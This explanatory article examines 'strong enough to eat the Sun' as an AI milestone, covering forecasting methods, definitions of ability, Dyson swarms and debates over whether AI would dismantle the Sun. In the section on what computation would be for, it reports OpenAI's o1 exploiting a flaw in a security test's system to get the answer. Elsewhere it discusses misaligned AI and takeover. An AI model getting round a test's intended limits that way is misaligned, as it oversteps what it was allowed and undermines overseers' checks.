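# AI capability thresholds such as "strong enough to eat the Sun" and how their timing relates to other milestones

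## Forecasting milestones and where the Sun threshold comes from

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI), or the world, will reach one or more described states, called milestones. Some milestones are modest, such as a given score on a programming test, and others are large, such as the replacement of most office work. One of the most extreme is AI "strong enough to eat the Sun", which is AI that could take the Sun apart and turn at least half of it into machines. This is a capability threshold, meaning that it concerns what AI could do under stated conditions, whether or not any AI does it. A few forecasters and writers have used this threshold or similar ones, partly because they find the usual milestones too vague.

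Those usual milestones compare AI with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period between AI of about human ability and AI far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how long it would last. Much of that disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in the 1960s, in a passage that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

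The Sun threshold lies beyond AGI and concerns a physical result. The nearest familiar idea is the Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors around the Sun that capture most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described such a scheme in 1960. Many people call it a "Dyson sphere", though few mean a solid shell. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a complete swarm would collect roughly two billion times as much energy as Earth receives.

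Eating the Sun goes further than building a swarm, which collects the star's light but leaves the star in place. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it in the essay *On Eating the Sun* as turning at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines, including computers and their supporting equipment. (Mass-energy counts matter as energy, by Einstein's E = mc².) Taylor's reason for wanting the matter as well as the light is a physical limit on computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the maximum number of operations a computer can perform each second is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Anyone who wanted as much computation as physics allows would therefore want matter, and the Sun holds more than 99% of the matter in the solar system.

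### Reading a forecast

Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and report a few points from that distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. A 10/50/90 forecast adds the dates for 10% and 90%. For example, someone in 2026 who answers 2028, 2035 and 2060 gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2060, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The gaps in such forecasts are often uneven, here seven years and then 25, because a milestone that has not yet arrived can be delayed indefinitely but cannot arrive before the present.

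A forecaster's median can differ from the year they think most likely, called the mode. Newspapers confused the two when covering the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new model's output when every setting was at its median, and reported the difference as a delay. They also attributed results from forecaster Eli Lifland's settings to his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. The medians had moved later, as the group explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. But some of the articles wrongly implied that the group had once been confident of 2027.

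Many forecasts are also conditional, and the condition can shift the date by years. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters about AGI. In the resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A person who held exactly these views would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance (half of 80%) and would not reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065, so summarizing the forecast as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading.

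*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that the AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. This was previously unclear, because the forecasters' supplementary notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, while some of them were explicitly assuming there would be none. The group is therefore forecasting something different from the expert panel, even where both use the word AGI.

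Even a single forecaster's AGI dates can refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project has charted Kokotajlo's AGI medians back to 2018, when the figure was about 2070, by combining his forecasts of several different things. The early points come from a forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity". The November 2020 point is a date for the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how AI turns out. The November 2023 point is a date for the automation of 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo may well have expected all of these at about the same time, but someone who expects years to pass between them could not read the chart as the history of one forecast.

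### From the Dyson sphere to the Sun

In the October 2023 podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the host Dwarkesh Patel asked when there would be an AI "capable of building a Dyson sphere". Christiano, a safety researcher who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, though he found the phrasing slightly odd because so much would depend on physical infrastructure.

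The next exchange in the conversation shows how easily different milestones can be confused. Patel found 40% by 2040 rather late, and compared it with the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. But Amodei had talked about AI that could pass for a well-educated person for an hour or so, which is a much lower bar than a Dyson sphere. Christiano asked which of the two figures Patel was objecting to, and then distinguished the date when AI could do human jobs from the date when it could build a Dyson sphere. He said that for a Dyson sphere by 2030, AI would probably have to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview.

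Taylor's *On Eating the Sun*, published on the online forum LessWrong on 8 January 2025, mostly argues that something will probably eat the Sun within the next 10,000 years. At the end, Taylor wrote that the timing of Sun-eating seems better defined than the timing of "human-level AGI" or superintelligence, because it has become hard to know what people mean by AGI. Taylor noted that AGI already exists if it means a system that answers mathematics questions better than the average person, and called defining it as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit an "obvious legal fiction".

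The second example, in the news at the time, was a deal under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on how AGI was defined. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording over the years. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would be hard for a court to apply. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

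That test did not last. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced the following April that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone.

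Taylor's two examples fail as milestones for different reasons. Beating the average person at mathematics is a real capability, but AI reached that level without any agreement that AGI had arrived. The profit test was very precise, and it even had the form of a capability threshold, since it depended on how much the systems could earn. But the figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, and a product can make large profits without being generally intelligent. A milestone therefore has to be precise and also track what forecasters care about.

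Taylor thought that eating the Sun did both. The essay says it "tracks a certain stage in AGI capability", and that other physical thresholds might do the same for earlier stages. In a reply to a reader, Taylor explained that people tend to picture intelligence as a line going up on a graph, but it is unclear what the line implies. A physical outcome gives the line a meaning clearly distinct from higher scores on mathematics tests. This is a fair point, but the essay makes little use of the precision that such a threshold allows. Its only date is an outer limit of 10,000 years, which Taylor called conservative.

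In *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest in a yearly series, Taylor observed that the term "AGI" grows less useful over time, and the forecasts collected there support this because they define it so differently. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, by which he meant an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Taylor marked the prediction false. The researcher Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, meaning AI that can replace people for less money in most jobs, weighted by power. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that AGI, in the sense of AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was still decades away or longer. Because the definitions differ, the dates alone don't show how much, if at all, these people disagree about the future of AI.

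A few months after the essay, in spring 2025, Simon Skade published a forecast in *Towards Keeperhood's Shortform*, a running page of short notes on LessWrong. It gave a 10% chance that the Sun would start to be eaten within 3 years, a 50% chance within 12 and a 90% chance within 37. Skade has a background in research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The forecast assumed that no government action would block nearly all AI progress and that no huge global catastrophe would happen first. Skade said that little careful thought had gone into it, and its history suggests the same. The first version was about when the Earth would get eaten, and after an exchange with a reader Skade changed "earth" to "sun" but kept the same three numbers. That autumn Skade revised the forecast towards earlier dates, but also changed the milestone to "dyson sphere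 level capability", which AI might have for years without using.

By 2026 the Dyson sphere had become a stock example of what might soon follow the automation of AI research. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published in July 2026 in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, takes the example literally. JS Denain and Anson Ho, who wrote it in a personal capacity, split the usual story into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it does all the work of AI research, which they find quite plausible and which they and others have studied. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build Dyson swarms or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years. They argue that hardly anyone has worked out how hard those things are to build. They want some researchers to pick a technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long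 the work would take.

Taylor wanted the threshold to be a clearer marker of how capable AI had become, whereas Denain and Ho treat the construction itself as the unknown. They also doubt that economic output can serve as a proxy for construction. They ask whether people would have spread to the stars if AI had raised world output a hundredfold, which the output figure alone would not show.

Readers of such a forecast therefore need to know first what the threshold means, because the dates when AI can build a Dyson sphere, when something begins to eat the Sun and when half the Sun is gone could be very different. They also need to know when AI might reach the threshold, which depends on how fast AI improves and how much has to be built. Finally, they need to know what else happens before and after that date in research, work, the economy and political control.

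## What "strong enough to eat the Sun" has to specify

After Christiano's interview, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, where people bet play money, opened a market on the phrase Patel had used. One trader in *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* asked whether the AI only had to draw up the plans or also had to command enough industry to carry them out. Another asked how anyone would test for such a capability, and a third said that people are arguably capable already and would just need a long time. The market's creator replied that the AI must be able to command the productive capacity, that people are definitely not capable at present, and that time would "probably be a factor".

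"Strong enough to eat the Sun" leaves the same things open. A forecaster can settle them by filling in the blanks of a schema:

> At date *t*, AI with resources *R* and no opposition would, if it tried, achieve outcome *O* within *T* years with probability at least *p*.

The threshold date is the first *t* at which this is true. The schema combines points that forecasters and philosophers have made separately, so conclusions drawn from it about particular cases are analysis, not established findings.

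### Filling in the blanks

The word "AI" could refer to one copy of a model, a population of copies, or a whole civilization that includes AI. Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the same difficulty arises with ordinary language models. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (short pieces of text) and scores every possible next token. Getting readable answers also requires software that cuts text into tokens and uses the scores to choose the next one, and companies often add filters, hidden instructions and tools. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat the rest as background conditions.

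For a project the size of the Sun, it is more natural to consider many copies of an AI than a single one, but the forecaster then has to say how many copies there are and how fast they work. In their Epoch AI essay, Denain and Ho suggest specifying both numbers and the physical equipment that the AIs control. One of their examples is a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

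The outcome also needs an amount. Taylor's definition requires at least half of the Sun's mass-energy, but people use "Dyson sphere" to mean very different amounts of power. *Which occurs first*, an online post about a bet with Professor Gabe Weil, counts a Dyson sphere as built once humanity uses more than 17 exawatts (17 billion billion watts), about 100 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Manifold market *Before what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* requires 1% of the Sun's output, or roughly 20 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Christiano took the term to mean about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A little later he described the task as "a factor of a billion growth from where we're at today". If he meant growth in energy use, that target is about 10,000 times smaller, because people use only about a ten-thousandth of the power that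 Earth receives from the Sun.

The schema includes a probability *p* because even capable agents sometimes fail. On the simplest philosophical theory of ability, a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a problem for this theory: a good golfer who misses an easy putt did try, so the theory implies that the golfer was unable to make it. The philosopher Romy Jaster answers that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to do the thing. *p* is that proportion.

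The required success rate, *p*, is easily confused with the forecaster's own uncertainty. Someone might give a 50% chance that, by 2040, there will be AI that would succeed at least 90% of the time. Here *p* is 90%, and the 50% expresses the forecaster's uncertainty. Lowering *p* to 10% would make the milestone easier to reach, so the forecast dates would be earlier.

The "no opposition" condition separates skill at engineering from skill at conflict. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The schema's condition is weaker because it only supposes that no threat arises, so AI could pass the threshold without being able to defeat anyone.

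### How the time limit and the resources move the date

Exact definitions matter most to people who expect powerful AI soon. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that for someone with a timeline of a few years, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple their median forecast.

A simplified example shows how this works for the time limit *T* and the resources *R*. Suppose the outcome is Christiano's Dyson sphere, with a billion times the power that Earth receives from the Sun, and AI gets there by repeatedly doubling its energy supply. Starting from what people use today, the supply has to grow by a factor of about 10 trillion, which takes 43 doublings. Each doubling can take 28 months on average if AI has 100 years, but only 12 weeks if it has 10.

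Turning these figures into dates also requires knowing how fast AI-run industry improves. Suppose that at the start of 2032 AI could run an industry that doubles every 28 months, and that the shortest doubling time it can achieve halves every year after that. Both numbers are invented for the example.

| Energy supply at the start | Time allowed | Doublings needed | Longest average doubling time | Threshold date |
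|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world supply | 100 years | 43 | 28 months | start of 2032 |
| Today's world supply | 10 years | 43 | 12 weeks | spring 2035 |
| Today's world supply | 1 year | 43 | 8 days | summer 2038 |
| A millionth of today's | 10 years | 63 | 8 weeks | late 2035 |

Cutting the time limit from 100 years to 10 moves the threshold date by more than three years, even though the AI is unchanged. Cutting the starting supply to a millionth, about the output of one small power station, moves the date by only roughly half a year, because a millionfold difference is just 20 doublings.

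The starting resources would matter much more if AI lacked something it couldn't easily make, such as its first robots. The example also leaves out anything that might stop an industry from doubling so many times. If the time limit is shorter than the minimum physics allows, AI will never reach the threshold, however good it becomes.

### Christiano's objection

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Christiano called the ability to build a Dyson sphere "sort of a property of a civilization" because building one takes so much physical infrastructure. If he is right, a date for the threshold is partly a forecast about mines, factories and rockets, which makes it a worse measure of AI capability.

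The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which also requires being in a position to do it. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin makes a related distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on what an agent is like inside, and wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two identical copies of an AI would have the same narrow abilities even if one were in a data centre today and the other in a solar system already full of automated factories. Only the second may have the wide ability to build a Dyson sphere, which is the kind of ability Christiano is right about.

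But AI can still have a general ability of its own. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, argues that we judge a general ability against a set of hypothetical circumstances, which need not exist at the time. People who say they can play tennis usually mean on a regulation court in good weather, so being unable to play in a desert sandstorm would not prove them wrong. The resources *R* specify these circumstances for AI. Even a language model's ability to write an essay depends on the software around its core function, so an essay and a Dyson sphere both require support, but in different amounts.

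The objection does show that forecasters have to choose between two kinds of *R*. One is a fixed stock, such as the world's factories, robots and rockets in 2026, which makes the threshold date depend only on how AI improves. The other is whatever exists at date *t*. The threshold date then also depends on how industry grows, and it could come earlier because previous AIs have already built much of what is needed. Christiano seems to have had the second kind in mind, since he doubted a date as early as 2030 partly because of how much industry would have to grow.

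*R* also has to specify whether people may help. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what its users can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware itself. Similarly, people and AI together might be able to build a Dyson swarm some time before AI could build one alone.

### When AI could do it, when the work starts and when it is finished

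A forecast about eating the Sun can refer to when AI could do it, when the work starts, or when the work is finished. Skade's original forecast was about the start, while the October 2025 update was about capability, so a reader can't tell how much of the move to earlier dates came from faster AI progress and how much from the new question.

These dates may not come in the expected order. AI might be able to eat the Sun years before it starts, or never start, if neither the AI nor anyone controlling it wants to. The work could also start before AI meets the schema's definition of capable. For example, someone might begin launching solar collectors with technology that would take a thousand years to complete a swarm, which is too slow if *T* is 10 years.

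The start of eating the Sun is also hard to define. AI might take Mercury apart for materials long before it takes any from the Sun, and the Sun already loses some matter naturally. A forecast about the start therefore needs its own definition, such as the removal of the first 1% of the Sun's mass.

Completion is the easiest criterion to check. The Manifold market on a completed Dyson sphere requires at least three independent space agencies to confirm the energy captured, and it counts a structure built by people, by AI or by both. A capability that nobody has used is harder to confirm, so one trader on the earlier Manifold market suggested asking when AI will "begin serious construction". People could observe that, but it is a different question from when AI becomes capable of the work.

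In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a similar problem with AI research. People may not notice when AI first becomes able to carry on that research without them, because nobody would hand the work over to AI that is barely adequate. People are also unlikely to hand over the world's factories to test whether AI could eat the Sun. AI could have that capability even if nobody ever tests it, but forecasters would have to infer the date from smaller achievements.

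Christiano also switches between these dates in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Patel asked about capability, but Christiano said that AI would have to be doing human jobs some years before a 2030 Dyson sphere, which suggests that he was allowing time for construction. Patel took him to mean a gap of about two years between AI that can do all human cognitive work and a Dyson sphere. Christiano replied that if "all" is meant literally, the gap is probably more like weeks or months.

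AI might become capable of the project within weeks or months. Completing the project that quickly would be extraordinary, since 43 doublings in six months means one about every four days.

### Four hard cases

**An AI that can design everything but has no robots** resembles another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but still knows how to ski and can teach other people. The AI may well pass the threshold if *R* includes robots or people who will follow its instructions, but it fails if *R* is only a data centre.

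Cotra expects this gap to close mainly through manufacturing. She thinks AI that had taken over AI research would probably need far less data than today's systems to learn to operate robots or run mines. The remaining work would mostly be making enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places. For measuring AI, a good choice of *R* is the stock of robots and factories that exists in some stated year. The AI's designs then count only if it can build them starting from existing machines.

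If present-day humanity took the 10,000 years that Taylor allows for eating the Sun, each of the 43 doublings in the earlier example could take more than 230 years, which is growth of about 0.3% a year. Nobody knows whether growth could continue for so long, but the required pace is modest.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a "wise singleton sustainability threshold", which people may already have passed for much the same reason. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters, explains that a set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. Here "wise" means patient and careful about risks to its own survival, and a "singleton" is internally coordinated and has no opponents. According to the guide, human intelligence appears to be sufficient.

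If the time limit is very long and nobody resists, people without advanced AI might also pass the threshold, which makes it a poor measure of AI capability. A limit of a few decades would exclude present-day humanity but could still include AI that can build much faster.

The threshold has to specify whether it includes an AI that could eat the Sun only by first building a better AI. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's terms for this distinction. An intelligence's direct reach covers the tasks it can carry out as it is, and its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first creating another kind of intelligence. If indirect reach counts, the threshold moves back to the automation of AI research, because AI that can keep improving AI might eventually produce one that can eat the Sun. It could move back even further, because human researchers might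 also build an AI that builds a better one.

The time limit helps a little, because all the research and construction would have to fit within *T* years. A stricter rule bars the AI from using any AI more capable than itself, but this is hard to apply to a long project, during which an AI would presumably keep learning. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. By that standard, any further training produces a different model, and an AI that learned during the project would break the rule within days.

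Giving a separate date for each version is more practical. The direct date shows how capable AI has become, but the indirect date matters more to someone who wants to know when events might become hard to stop. If takeoff lasts only months, the two dates will be close together, but a slow takeoff could put them decades apart.

**An AI that could do it but is stopped.** Suppose an AI has the skill and resources to eat the Sun, but a government would shut it down as soon as it began. It would not succeed if it tried, so the simplest theory of ability implies that it can't. Philosophers have found the same problem with fragile objects. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile, and the packaging only masks its fragility.

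On that view, the AI is able to eat the Sun and the government masks its ability. The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects that, in an ordinary sense, people are unable to do something if an obstacle they have no say over would prevent it. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and they fit the two senses of ability in the tennis example, since the AI has the general ability but is in no position to use it.

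Under the schema, this AI has passed the threshold, because the definition assumes that nobody resists. An AI whose training has left it unable even to try also passes, because the definition assumes an attempt. But if opponents have already taken away an AI's factories, it passes only if *R* is a fixed stock of resources that still includes those factories.

A forecaster predicting what will happen to the Sun would need a stricter version of the threshold, in which other people and AIs can fight back. The date would then depend on how strong those opponents are, and if they improve as quickly as the AI does, the AI might never reach the threshold.

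## Whether an AI that could eat the Sun would do it

The threshold schema assumes that AI tries to eat the Sun. Anyone forecasting what will actually happen to the Sun also needs a reason to think that whoever could eat it would choose to. Taylor's argument in *On Eating the Sun* has five steps:

- Computers need mass-energy, and more of it allows more computation.
- Nearly all the mass-energy within four light-years of Earth is in the Sun.
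- More computation helps with almost any goal.
- A world that acts as a single agent would therefore convert the Sun into machines, and so would a world of competing groups.
- Technology is improving so quickly that this will probably happen within 10,000 years.

The claim about where the mass-energy is needs little defence, since the next-nearest star is 4.25 light-years away. The other steps are more doubtful.

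### Why computers might need the Sun's matter

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses quantum mechanics to derive a limit on computing speed. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* of time to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second. Splitting the energy among more parts slows each part but leaves the total rate the same. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

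A computer could reach this limit only by turning all its matter into energy and controlling the result, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, tens of billions of times fewer than the limit. Half the Sun has only about three million times the mass of Mercury, so improving computers could in principle add more computation than using the Sun's matter would. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible would do both, but one that needed a fixed amount might get it from a planet.

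Taylor also assumes that computers need matter much more than they need power. That assumption depends on reversible computing. Erasing a bit releases heat, but the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in steps that can be undone, which in principle release none. Lloyd expects real computers to release some heat anyway, because correcting errors erases bits. Even with only one error in every 10 billion operations, his one-kilogram computer would have to shed 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the Sun gives off. Practical computers would have to run far more slowly, and they might still run short of power or cooling before they ran short of matter. A Dyson swarm would help supply power while leaving the Sun in place.

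### What the computation would be for

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence. For example, an AI whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both use more computers.

Taylor argues that if many groups compete, each is under pressure to use the Sun before the others do, because groups with more machines and better technology have an advantage. Taylor expects a world that acts as a single agent to eat the Sun too, even though it has no such pressure and might want to avoid decisions that are hard to reverse, because it could later turn the machines into something else.

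The competitive case is more convincing because it takes only one willing group that the others can't stop. The case for a single agent depends on what the agent wants. Taylor thinks the Earth's matter would probably provide enough computation to work out how to eat the Sun, so that research doesn't require the Sun. The agent would need some further use for the Sun's computation, such as a goal with no upper limit.

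In a comment on the essay, David Matolcsi doubts that a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would necessarily have a goal that led it to dismantle the Sun. It might only want to survive, or to finish one large task. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is more likely than humanity to dismantle the Sun, but sees no reason to be confident that it would.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives several reasons to expect AI to want more. Companies would regard an easygoing AI as a failure and build a more driven one, because driven AIs solve harder problems and make more money. An easygoing AI might also build a driven successor, if that were the easiest way to get what it wanted. And training might produce goals with a hundred parts, at least one of which could always be satisfied slightly better with a little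 more energy.

Yudkowsky cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as an example of drive. During a security test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program and had that copy print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence within a task, but not of a goal without limits. The chess program Stockfish, another of his examples, competes for every pawn during a game but doesn't try to get more after the game ends.

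His point about goals with many parts is more relevant. If each of 100 parts had an independent 5% chance of being unlimited, the chance that at least one was unlimited would be over 99%. But the same arithmetic applies to restraint. Christiano has argued that the more mixed an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a few of them are for giving weaker beings what they want, as some human preferences are. An AI could therefore want more energy and also, to a small degree, want people to get what they want. Its choice would depend on how strong each preference was and how much energy it would give up by holding back.

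### If people are still in charge

Matolcsi's main objection is ethical. Many people, probably most, will want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and to have children who do the same. Matolcsi therefore thinks that if humanity dismantles the Sun, it will probably be because a dictatorship has overruled them, and even compared this to sending the Amish to extermination camps. After another reader objected, Matolcsi admitted to having perhaps been too angry, and accepted that dismantling the Sun would be less objectionable after thousands of years than within 20.

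Another commenter pointed out that artificial lights could imitate the Sun for everyone on Earth using less than a billionth of its output. People who only want daylight could therefore have it without the Sun, so the objection is strongest for those who value the Sun itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects them to be a small minority. He argues that people who don't want to leave the solar system, or to become minds running on computers, would be giving up more than 99% of the matter and energy available to them. His best guess is that they would very likely choose to use it within 200 years.

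Matolcsi replied that people in a good future would already have nearly all the material goods they wanted, and that many people distrust drastic change. About 20% of Americans refused a potentially life-saving COVID vaccine, and a new sky would be much stranger to accept than a vaccine. Matolcsi thinks there is a less than 50% chance that such people would dismantle the Sun, even over thousands of years. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has faced such a choice.

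One proposed compromise would remove two-thirds of the Sun's mass and use mirrors to give Earth more light. The remainder would be a small red star that could burn for trillions of years. This would still count as eating the Sun by Taylor's definition if enough of the removed matter became machines.

### What waiting would cost

Matolcsi also proposed a gentler way to get the same resources. A swarm too thin to notice from Earth could power a large industry, which could send probes to dismantle other stars. Matolcsi guessed that this would delay the AI by a few years at most.

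A commenter called Raemon replied that even a two-year delay would lose a lot, because the universe is expanding and some distant galaxies pass out of reach every year. Raemon estimated the loss at about 200 galaxies containing 80 trillion stars, or 0.00000004% of the total.

But leaving the Sun intact may not cause such a delay. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed to a calculation that six hours of the Sun's output would provide the energy for most of the probes a civilization would want to send to other galaxies. Even if that estimate were 100 times too low, the probes would need less than a month of the Sun's output. Raemon accepted that eating the Sun would make little difference to how much of the universe a civilization could reach.

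One reader argued that eating the Sun is reversible and letting it burn is not, so environmentalists should want to eat it as soon as possible. The fuel lost to burning is a reason to eat the Sun eventually, but hardly a reason to do it within Taylor's 10,000 years, because the Sun burns slowly. It fuses about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen every second, which adds up to only about a ten-millionth of its mass in that time.

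Matolcsi imagined how people who love the Sun might secure a delay by giving up part of their own shares of the universe. Suppose everyone alive received an equal share, and each year of waiting lost a billionth of the universe. That loss equals about eight people's shares, which 80 people could cover by giving up 10% each. Matolcsi's figure was 160 people, apparently doubled to allow for the fuel the Sun burns. At that rate, some 10,000 traditionalist families could protect the Sun for 200 years. Matolcsi assumed that the Sun burns a billionth of its mass each year, which is about 100 times too much, so fewer people would be needed.

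### Whether AI would leave the Sun alone if asked

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that if a superintelligence built a Dyson sphere, leaving even a tiny gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up some energy. He is replying to people who say the solar system is so big that superintelligences would have no reason to bother Earth. He compares asking for the gap to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but won't pay unless he wants to. People might not be able to earn the sunlight by working for the AI either, since it might produce more with that sunlight than they could. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

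Several readers objected to the comparison because Arnault has given large sums to charity. One thought he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Another answered that humanity would not be the only candidate for such kindness, since every earlier generation of AI might have as good a claim to a planet. These replies do not refute Yudkowsky's narrower point that an agent who can easily spare something will not give it up without some wish to do so.

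Leaving the whole Sun alone would mean giving up far more at first. The Sun is nearly everything available to an AI confined to the solar system. But Raemon's figures imply that about 2 × 10²³ stars are within reach. To an AI that expected to use them all, losing one star would matter less than losing a trillionth of a dollar does to someone with $170 billion. If the AI was patient, even a very weak wish to respect people's feelings about the Sun might then be enough for it to leave the Sun alone. But a slightly kind AI might instead eat the Sun and give people lamps, so kindness raises the chance that humans survive more than the chance that the Sun does.

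A reader of Skade's forecast suggested that AI might keep honouring even an arbitrary request after becoming far more intelligent, despite strong arguments for dropping it. The reader was discussing a request to leave Earth alone, but the same could apply to the Sun. But *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, argues that AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour, and that people couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking a promise. This is a strong objection to bargaining with an AI that doesn't care about people. It matters less if the AI has come to want what people asked for, because it wouldn't need the threat of punishment.

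Humanity may be able to bargain even with an AI that doesn't care about people. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity succeeds in building AI that shares its goals, it should later run many simulations of worlds like ours. Whenever a misaligned AI took over a simulated world but left people free on Earth, the simulators would give it 10 real planets. An AI that had just taken over the real world couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations. If it valued all planets equally, sparing Earth would be worthwhile as long as it thought the chance of being in a simulation was more than 1 in 11. Matolcsi expects AIs with limited goals to be even easier to persuade, since one more planet is worth little to them. But the proposal only requires that people can live on Earth, and an AI could arrange that and still eat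 the Sun.

### What this means for forecasts

A forecast that someone will start eating the Sun by a given date combines two probabilities:

> P(Sun-eating starts by the date) = P(AI is capable by the date) × P(someone chooses to start by the date, given that AI is capable)

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give an 80% chance that AI will be able to eat the Sun by 2200. They agree about who is likely to be in control if it can, but disagree about what those in control would do. All the numbers are invented.

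| Who is in control | Chance, according to both | Chance they start by 2200, according to Ana | Chance they start by 2200, according to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 70% | 5% |
| One misaligned AI | 30% | 95% | 40% |
| Competing AIs | 20% | 95% | 50% |
| Overall | | 82.5% | 24.5% |

Multiplying by 80% gives Ana a 66% chance that Sun-eating starts by 2200, and Ben about 20%. Ana's median date is therefore before 2200, while Ben's is later, or doesn't exist if he thinks the Sun will probably never be eaten. Someone who saw only those dates might conclude that Ben expects slower AI progress than Ana, even though they agree completely about it.

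If nobody had started eating the Sun by 2200 and there was no other evidence, Ana should lower her chance that AI was capable of it from 80% to about 41%. Ben should lower his only to about 75%, because he didn't think a capable AI was very likely to start.

Skade gave a 90% chance that the Sun would start to be eaten within 37 years, so both probabilities in the formula must be at least 90%. If they are equal, each is about 95%. Skade was therefore very confident that an AI would choose to eat the Sun, as well as that it would be able to, but few of the arguments about that choice justify so much confidence.

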